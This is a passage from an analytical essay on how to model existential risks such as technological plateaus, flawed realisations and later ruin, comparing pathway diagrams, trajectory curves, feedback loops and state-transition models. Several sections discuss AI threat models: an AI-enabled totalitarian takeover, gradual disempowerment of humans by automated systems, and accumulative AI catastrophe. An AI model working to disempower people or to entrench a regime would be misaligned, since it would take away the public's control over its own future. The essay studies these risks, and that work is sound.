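Bostrom warns more generally against a reactive approach to existential risk, in which people observe what happens, limit the damage and improve their safeguards for next time. This approach does not work when nobody gets a chance to learn from the failure. Extinction has the same problem, but people can learn about pandemics from smaller outbreaks. Christiano worries that AI might not provide such lessons, because people who are good at stopping small failures early may never see a medium-sized one. A contented plateau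 would provide even fewer lessons, since a temporary ban that everybody likes would not alarm anyone.

The framework does, however, already cover some unrecognised harm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a class of latent risks, which many people cause without knowing it. Asbestos was widely used before people realised it damaged health, and fossil fuels were burned on a large scale for many decades before people realised this contributed to climate change. Both caused physical damage that researchers could find. It is much less clear what evidence would show that a civilisation of intelligent machines had no experiences.

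The argument is weakest where the harm is obvious. People can see the harm a violent dictatorship does, and they may be able to act before it becomes permanent. Suppose a takeover has a 2 per cent chance of happening, and opponents would have a 40 per cent chance of reversing it in time. The risk of permanent dictatorship is then 1.2 per cent. Raising the opponents' chance to 70 per cent would cut the risk to 0.6 per cent, the same reduction as halving the chance of a takeover.

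People can also prepare a response that does not depend on anyone noticing harm. For example, a research ban could expire every twenty years unless governments renewed it. The ban could then end without anyone recognising it as a catastrophe, although governments might renew a sufficiently popular ban every time.

This problem mostly does not affect subsequent ruination. Hostile aliens would do visible harm, and if humanity could not respond, it would be because the aliens were too strong. The problem would arise only if a mature civilisation decayed without noticing.

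### Causes that nobody can list

Pathway diagrams name the steps towards a catastrophe so that people can find places to intervene. Subsequent ruination happens only after humanity reaches technological maturity, and Bostrom says some of a mature civilisation's capabilities "may not be fully imaginable from our current vantage point". He worries most about aliens or simulators, and nobody knows their abilities or motives either. The early boxes would therefore contain little but guesses, and people today could attach few interventions to them.

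The boxes are abstract enough, though, to cover dangers we know little about. Whatever a dangerous technology turns out to be, someone has to develop it before anyone can use it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues already include classes for unforeseen harm, which might come from nanotechnology or a high-energy physics experiment, and for enemies, including aliens, who hunt down survivors. They also recommend measures that don't require a list of dangers, such as regular horizon scanning, a systematic search for new threats.

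Ignorance is also a problem for extinction risks, which the diagrams are supposed to cover. Bostrom writes that most of the existential risk over the next century may lie in speculative scenarios whose probabilities nobody can calculate rigorously. If unknown causes made a diagram useless, many diagrams of extinction would be useless too.

The remaining difference is one of degree, but it may be large. Suppose an analyst can say only that each of three steps towards ruin has a probability between 0.1 and 10 per cent. The probability of all three is then between one in a billion and one in a thousand. The diagram could still describe a possible path, but it would hardly help anyone decide how much to worry about it. Most of the horizon scanning for threats to a mature civilisation would fall to that civilisation.

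The argument applies only partly to flawed realisation, which also involves mature technology. The decisive mistake might come much earlier and involve technology that people can already foresee. The argument hardly applies to plateauing, since a civilisation stuck slightly above our own level would use technology much like ours.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Several of these arguments are much weaker when a bad future begins with a distinct event such as a coup. How a catastrophe begins may therefore be a better predictor of how well it fits a diagram than its class in Bostrom's typology. To separate the two factors, the table sorts catastrophes by whether humanity survives and whether the onset is sudden.

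| | Sudden onset | Gradual onset |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out | An engineered pandemic kills everyone: fits well | Births stay too low for centuries until nobody is left: fits badly |
| Humanity survives | A totalitarian regime seizes the world and keeps it with mature technology: fits fairly well | Humans slowly lose influence to automated systems with measurable goals: fits badly |

The totalitarian takeover fits most of the boxes in the Convergence Analysis diagram. Researchers develop AI that can replace soldiers and police, other groups obtain it, and one of them uses it to seize power. The coup is the harmful event. Civilisation does not collapse, so the path follows the arrow directly from the harmful event to existential catastrophe. Restricting access to the technology would be prevention, and resisting the new regime would be mitigation. The diagram's main weakness here is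 that the last arrow omits the years in which the regime makes itself permanent, but one more box would fix that.

Slow extinction fits the diagrams less well, even though extinction is one of the types they are supposed to suit best. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention an environmental change that reduces the average number of viable offspring below replacement, and they can classify it as a risk to humanity's habitat. But a diagram of its pathway would have few distinct steps. A population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year halves in about 69 years and falls by nine-tenths in about 230. At some point this counts as civilisational collapse, which includes a drastic fall in population, even if no one died early and no year was worse than the one before.

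The same path to a coup can also lead to different classes in Bostrom's typology. The result is a plateau if the regime freezes technology and a flawed realisation if it rules with mature technology.

The pattern also appears in other classes. A nuclear war from which civilisation never recovers fits the diagram well, but a collapse caused by slowly depleting a natural resource is one of the slow catastrophes that Convergence Analysis excluded separately. An alien attack fits from the first strike onwards, even if nobody can fill in the earlier boxes. A good government that turns into a tyranny over ten thousand years fits badly throughout.

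How well a catastrophe fits a pathway diagram seems to depend mainly on whether people can recognise the harm while there is still time to act, rather than on speed itself. Suppose everyone replaces their brain with software within a single year, and nobody ever learns that the software is unconscious. Despite the sudden onset, there is no recognisable harm to mitigate. Global warming is gradual, but people can see some of the damage and respond to it. Sudden catastrophes are usually easier to recognise in time than gradual ones, so onset is a useful but imperfect guide to fit.

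These judgements rest on a few chosen cases, and a different selection might turn up more exceptions. Bostrom's classes probably still have some predictive value, because a collapse always involves a visible loss, whereas a plateau or a flawed realisation may not. It was therefore reasonable for Convergence Analysis to leave the three types out of a general diagram. But an analyst who excluded every case of these types would miss totalitarian takeovers, which can be shown as a pathway. Bostrom warns that research money may go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines can study by familiar methods, at the expense of areas such as totalitarianism.

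The next table shows how far each argument applies to each type after allowing for the objections. The last column gives the published premise. In every row, the step from that premise to a conclusion about diagrams is a reconstruction.

| Argument | Plateauing | Flawed realisation | Subsequent ruination | Published premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no initiating event | Yes, if progress fades without a ban or takeover | Partly, if humanity simply never uses its technology well | No | Greaves on non-events |
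| Nobody can observe the moment of arrival | Yes, if it looks like a pause | Yes, if the lock-in is secret or gradual | Only if the decline is gradual | Greaves on secret lock-in; Christiano on gradual failure |
| The outcome depends on values | No, if the last box only describes technology | Yes, though neutral wording helps | Yes, though neutral wording helps | Bostrom on normative definitions |
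| Response and recovery have nothing to work on | Yes, if people are content | Yes, if the harm is invisible | Rarely | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues on recognising harm |
| Nobody can list the causes | Hardly | Partly | Yes, to a large degree | Bostrom on unimaginable capabilities |

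## Other ways to model the three types

Pathway diagrams work badly for a plateau that begins without an event and for a flawed state that nobody notices. Researchers also model the long-term future by describing whole trajectories, weaknesses in society, feedback loops or movements between states. Several of these methods work well when there is no event to describe, but they are usually worse than pathway diagrams in some other way.

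### Whole trajectories

Baum and colleagues define the long-term trajectory of human civilisation as the path it takes over the entire time it could exist. They distinguish four types. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is now into the distant future. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events do it significant harm. On a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course. On an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond the Earth into the reachable cosmos.

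A plateau close to today's level is a status quo trajectory. It can be drawn as a flat line, so it needs no initiating event. A flawed realisation would follow a technological transformation trajectory and perhaps an astronomical one later. Subsequent ruination would begin the same way, with a catastrophe afterwards. The four trajectory types describe what happens to civilisation regardless of whether it is good, so an astronomical trajectory could involve either unconscious machines or flourishing people spreading through the galaxies.

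One can include value in the model by plotting how much of it civilisation produces per century and measuring the area under the curve. The next table does this with invented numbers. In it, civilisation now produces 1 unit of value per century, a good mature civilisation would produce 1,000, and nothing can last longer than 10 million centuries, or a billion years.

| Future | Value per century | Total value | Share of the best future |
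|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting good maturity | Rises to 1,000 after 1,000 centuries | 10 billion | 100% |
| Subsequent ruination | Rises to 1,000, then falls to 0 after a million centuries | 1 billion | 10% |
| Flawed realisation | Rises to 5 after 1,000 centuries | 50 million | 0.5% |
| Plateau | Stays at 1 | 10 million | 0.1% |
| Early extinction | Falls to 0 after 10 centuries | 10 | Practically zero |

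In a pathway diagram, the last four futures would all end in the same box. When they are drawn as curves, the ruined civilisation still produces a hundred times as much value as the one that plateaus. Other numbers would give other rankings, but curves at least let us compare the types. A curve doesn't show why civilisation follows it or where people could intervene, both of which a pathway diagram shows well.

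Baum and colleagues find that status quo trajectories are unlikely to persist into the distant future, especially because of astronomical processes. This agrees with Bostrom's argument that plateaus eventually end, though they may end in extinction.

### Weak societies and small triggers

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object to the search for single events that lead directly to disaster. They first presented the argument in 2016, four years before Convergence Analysis published its diagrams. In their terms, an "existential hazard" such as a global nuclear war is sufficient for an existential catastrophe but not necessary, since a fragile society might succumb to something much smaller. They write the risk as a product:

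existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes it more likely to fail, and exposure is where the two meet. An earthquake, for example, is dangerous only if there are buildings or institutions in the earthquake zone that would fail during one.

Liu and colleagues give the three factors no units, but one can read them as probabilities. Suppose a society faces 50 small shocks in a century, and each has a 2 per cent chance of tipping it into permanent decline. The chance that at least one causes permanent decline is about 64 per cent. Preventing one shock lowers this only to 63 per cent, while halving the society's vulnerability to all of them lowers it to 39 per cent. A pathway diagram for a single shock would make preventing that shock look far more useful than it is.

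The weaknesses fall into four categories. Ontological ones come from existing at all in our place and time, passive ones from a failure to act, active ones from careless action, and intentional ones from a deliberate choice. Some of the examples bear on all three of Bostrom's types, though Liu and colleagues do not sort them by his classes. Bureaucratic interests that lock civilisation into bad arrangements, or practices and beliefs that become the same everywhere, could make a plateau or a flawed realisation harder to escape. Hostile aliens and the shutdown of a simulation, which they class as ontological, could ruin a mature civilisation.

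They also show how one measure can affect several risks. Surveillance with advanced AI might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents. It could also make nuclear deterrence less stable by exposing hidden weapons. A pathway diagram for pandemics would list surveillance under prevention and leave out the other two effects.

The approach is most useful when nobody can list the causes of a catastrophe, because people can strengthen institutions without knowing which threats they will face. It helps less when there is no event to count as a hazard. Liu and colleagues accept that even a very vulnerable society needs some catalyst, however minor, and if risk is calculated as a product, a hazard of zero makes the risk zero. Counting every small fall in the number of researchers as a hazard would cover a gradual end to technological progress,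 but then almost anything would be a hazard. Liu and colleagues also warn that attempts to reduce vulnerability may create new dangers, as Bostrom feared global controls on technology would.

### Loops

Every arrow in a pathway diagram leads towards the catastrophe, whereas the arrows in a feedback loop eventually lead back to the box where they started. For instance, more surveillance weakens the opposition to a ruler, which makes it easier for the ruler to expand surveillance. If each box stood for a single event, this loop would make an event one of its own causes.

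One can avoid loops in the diagram by splitting time into steps. For example, surveillance in 2030 weakens the opposition in 2031, which lets the ruler expand surveillance in 2032. All the arrows then point forwards in time, but each repetition of the loop needs its own copy of the boxes.

A causal loop diagram needs no copies, because its boxes stand for quantities that can rise and fall. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) explain the notation in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*. A plus sign on an arrow means that the second quantity changes in the same direction as the first, and a minus sign means that it changes in the opposite direction. If the signs round a loop multiply to a plus, the loop is reinforcing, or "positive", whether or not its effects are good. If they multiply to a minus, it is stabilising, or "negative". The surveillance loop has two minus signs,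 so it is reinforcing.

How far a reinforcing loop carries a change depends on its strength. Suppose a disturbance of size 1 comes back as k after one trip round the loop, as k² after two, and so on. If k is below 1, the total effect is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

This is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the effect keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. A small increase in k can therefore turn a minor problem into a disaster, but the plus and minus signs do not show the size of k.

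For plateaus and flawed realisations, the stabilising loops may matter more. Arnscheidt and colleagues picture a system as a ball in a valley, which rolls back after a push. They note that stabilising feedback can preserve a desirable state or trap a system in an undesirable one. Suppose a regime tightens its ban on research whenever invention revives. A loop diagram can show this with just two arrows, a plus from invention to enforcement and a minus from enforcement back to invention. A pathway diagram leaves out this loop, which keeps the plateau in place.

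### A loop diagram built from evidence

Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021), in *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, built a large causal loop diagram of how climate change could lead through food shortages to the collapse of societies. They screened about 3,000 publications from a database of academic literature and kept 41 that used data on the period since 1990. No modern society has collapsed as ancient ones did, so they looked for studies of things that accompany a collapse. Nine of the 41 concern starvation, 20 deaths in conflict and 12 emigration.

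They drew a separate diagram for each study and then merged them, which reduced about 950 variables to 39 and about 1,150 links to 105. If a study linked international food prices directly to conflict, for example, they routed the link through national prices, people's access to food and food insecurity. They adopted the version with the most support when studies disagreed about a relationship. The thickness of each line shows the amount of evidence for it, and the colour shows the kind.

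The finished diagram contains about 32,000 feedback loops. For example, conflict can worsen the food shortages that helped cause it, and people who flee can strain food supplies and public services in the country they reach, which may lead to further conflict. The evidence on food shortages and conflict is mostly statistical, while the evidence on migration and starvation comes mostly from interviews and surveys. Richards and colleagues found no empirical study of the last step, in which starvation, conflict and emigration lead to collapse.

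They also acknowledge that such a diagram is static. It does not show delays or which of the 32,000 loops would dominate. Showing these requires a simulation, and they consider existing simulations of collapse underdeveloped. Splitting their diagram into ten decades, with every link running from one decade to the next, would take 390 boxes and 945 arrows.

One could apply the same method to part of the path to a plateau, since economists have data on births, researchers and research productivity. There is far less evidence for modelling a flawed realisation or subsequent ruination, because nobody has observed a technologically mature civilisation. Every link in a diagram of either type would have as little evidence behind it as the missing last step in this diagram.

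Even with good evidence, loop diagrams soon become hard to read. In a comment on Aird and colleagues' post, Alexey Turchin, one of Baum's co-authors, recommended causal maps with fewer than ten elements. His own map, which started with the beginning of evolution and the accumulation of human biases, was tangled. Nine boxes allow at most 72 arrows from one box to another, while 39 allow 1,482. Turchin's limit suits a diagram for talking through a problem, but it leaves little room for everything that might keep a bad state in place.

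Aird later suggested another established method, the bowtie diagram, which puts one event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. A bowtie is easy to read, but it depends even more on having a central event.

### Losing the ability to respond

A single reinforcing loop may be enough to explain how people lose control of their future. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes a loop in which a threat weakens the ability to respond to it. In one example, a criminal gang gradually takes over a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police, so that each success leaves fewer people able to resist the next.

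They divide the ability to respond into reasoning, implementation and coordination. A group may fail to notice a problem, lack the means to solve it, or be unable to act together. They do not discuss Bostrom's classes, but each kind of loss matches a different case. People who can no longer tell that their machines are unconscious have lost some of their ability to reason about the problem. People under a dictatorship that has frozen technology may understand their situation but lack the means to change it. In an ephemeral realisation, rival powers can no longer coordinate.

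Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt argue that a spiral usually passes its point of no return well before the victims are powerless. A simple model shows why. Suppose a threat of size x grows by 10 per cent a year, and people can remove 10 units of it a year when it is small. Each unit of the threat reduces this capacity by 0.1. The threat then changes at the rate

dx/dt = 0.1x − (10 − 0.1x) = 0.2x − 10

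The threat shrinks if x is below 50 and grows if x is above 50. At the threshold, people still have half of their original capacity. If the threat starts at 51, it takes almost twenty years to use up their remaining capacity, and throughout that time they can fight back but cannot win without help. If the threat did not weaken people, the threshold would be 100.

Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt point out that a spiral need not end in death, so the model suits futures in which humanity survives. They conclude that the endgame of a catastrophe matters less than it appears, and that people should invest more in noticing and containing problems early. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors had earlier given the endgame its own layer in *Defence in Depth*.

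The claim that most existential risk works this way is less secure. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt argue that humanity now has a fair amount of control over its environment and probably would not want a terrible outcome, so it must lose some of that control before one happens. They admit that the argument is not tight. It fails for a contented plateau, whose inhabitants may get exactly what they want. Their own best objection is that humanity may already lack enough control, because it cannot see large problems coming or coordinate against them. That could describe a world in which births stay too low for centuries. A sudden alien attack on a mature civilisation would not fit the claim either, because the danger would come from outside and the defenders might never have been strong enough.

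### Gradual pathways in AI

AI researchers have recently tried to describe gradual catastrophes in more detail. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive hypothesis with an accumulative one. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently cripples humanity. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event triggers an irreversible collapse.

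Her method is systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance spreads through a network, grows through cascades and feedback, and pushes the whole system past a threshold. She applies it to the economy, politics and the military. In her main scenario, set in 2040, convincing fakes have ruined public debate, household devices are used to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these might be manageable alone, but together they leave society much less able to withstand a shock.

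The accumulative path is gradual but ends with a trigger and a collapse. In Bostrom's typology, it is therefore an unrecovered collapse, or extinction if nobody survives. It supports the view that a gradual onset is a problem for pathway diagrams in every class of risk, but it is not a model of a flawed realisation.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) comes closer to describing a flawed realisation. It argues that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through existing trends and incentives, without any single transformative advance in AI. This would not require a collapse, since the economy could keep growing while institutions stopped serving human interests. If this became permanent and destroyed most of the possible value, it would be a flawed realisation.

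Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist, which he thinks could slow, divert or reverse the trend. Even the expectation of powerful AI might cause what he calls a social singularity, an abrupt social upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can start the run that makes it fail.

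Jedlička's criticism is partly right, because a model of society with no stabilising loops will predict disaster too easily. But Kasirzadeh does mention resistance. In her account of politics, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it, so resistance feeds the loop. Her sketch of the accumulative path also allows for temporary recoveries. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how strong the stabilising feedback would be. Jedlička's historical comparisons, which he describes as mainly heuristic, cannot settle that. Successful resistance also would not always lead to a good future, since a movement that permanently stopped all technological progress would create a plateau.

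These accounts are mostly verbal, but at least one paper has turned such a process into a flowchart. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as non-linear and lacking a single defining event, but still draws a path in which AI becomes capable and widespread, displaces people from jobs that could support them, and eventually leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Most of the suggested interventions, such as making sure people's needs are met, come late in the path.

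This flowchart is a partial counterexample to the claim that gradual catastrophes are hard to show in pathway diagrams. It works because it follows a harm that everyone would notice. People who cannot afford food know that something is wrong, so they have a clear problem to respond to. It omits the loss of influence over culture and government, which could happen while everyone was well fed.

### Moving between states

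A state-transition model includes only the state humanity is in and the probability of moving to another, not the steps of the pathway between them. The example below uses invented probabilities, chosen for easy calculation. Each row gives the chance of being in each state a century later.

| State now | Present state | Plateau | Flawed maturity | Good maturity | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
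| Present state | 90% | 1% | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Plateau | 1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

For now, no arrows lead out of flawed maturity, good maturity or extinction. The arrow from the plateau back to the present state creates a loop, which is fine here because each step takes a century.

Let p be the chance that humanity eventually reaches good maturity from its present state, and q the chance that it does so from the plateau. Then

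p = 0.04 + 0.01q + 0.90p

q = 0.01p + 0.985q

The second equation gives q = 2p/3. Substituting this into the first gives p = 3/7, or about 43 per cent, so q is about 29 per cent. The 57 per cent left after p is split between flawed maturity (32 per cent) and extinction (25 per cent). If extinction were the only way off the plateau, p would be 40 per cent.

To measure how bad the plateau is, let r be the chance per century of returning from it and x the chance of extinction. The second equation becomes q = p × r/(r + x). If only good maturity has value, entering the plateau removes x/(r + x) of the value that extinction would remove. Under Greaves's formula, entering the plateau is an existential catastrophe if that fraction exceeds her threshold of 50 or 90 per cent.

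| Return per century | Extinction per century | Average length of plateau | Chance of good maturity from the plateau | Loss compared with extinction | Catastrophe at 50%? | At 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 6,700 years | 29% | 33% | No | No |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 16,700 years | 7% | 83% | Yes | No |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 19,600 years | 0.8% | 98% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 670,000 years | 29% | 33% | No | No |

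The plateau in the last row lasts a hundred times as long as the one in the first row but is no more severe, because two out of three exits still lead back to the present state. By the lower threshold, a plateau is a catastrophe only if it is more likely to end in extinction than in recovery.

How humanity enters the plateau makes no difference to this result. Suppose the chance of entering it doubled to 2 per cent a century and the chance of staying in the present state fell by the same amount. The world would be more dangerous, with p down to 41 per cent, but the plateau would still be a third as bad as extinction. A treaty, a coup and a slow decline in research are equally grave in the model if they lead to states with the same exits, so the model can handle a plateau that has no initiating event.

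The model also needs a time limit when exit rates are very low. Suppose the chance of return is one in 10 million per century and the chance of extinction is half that. The ratio is the same as in the first row, but there is a 22 per cent chance that neither will have happened after a billion years, when the sun may make the Earth uninhabitable. The chance of returning before then is only 52 per cent, and a return might come too late to leave much time to benefit from it.

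Each of the other two types needs only one more arrow. If flawed maturity had a 0.01 per cent chance per century of turning into good maturity and no other exit, it would always become good maturity eventually, after a million years on average, and p would rise to 75 per cent. If it also had an equal chance per century of ending in extinction, p would be 59 per cent. For subsequent ruination, the arrow runs from good maturity to a ruined state. Any constant risk makes ruin certain eventually, so a better measure is then the number of centuries that humanity spends in good maturity. With a one in a million risk per century, the expected number is 3/7 of a million, or about 430,000.

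Unlike the pathway diagrams, this model does not show how anything happens, so it cannot be used to work out what people should do. Someone must also decide which mature civilisations count as good. The model is also memoryless, so a regime in its thousandth year has the same chance of falling as one in its first. If rulers become harder to remove with time, or if the way a plateau began affects how it could end, the modeller has to split the plateau into several states.

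Suppose, for example, that each century a new regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling, which returns humanity to its present state, and a 10 per cent chance of becoming entrenched. Once entrenched, it has a 0.01 per cent chance per century of falling and a 0.5 per cent chance per century of ending in extinction. When the regime takes power, humanity's chance of reaching good maturity drops to 51 per cent of what it was. Doubling the new regime's chance of falling would raise this to 67 per cent, while doubling the entrenched regime's chance of falling would raise it only to 52 per cent.
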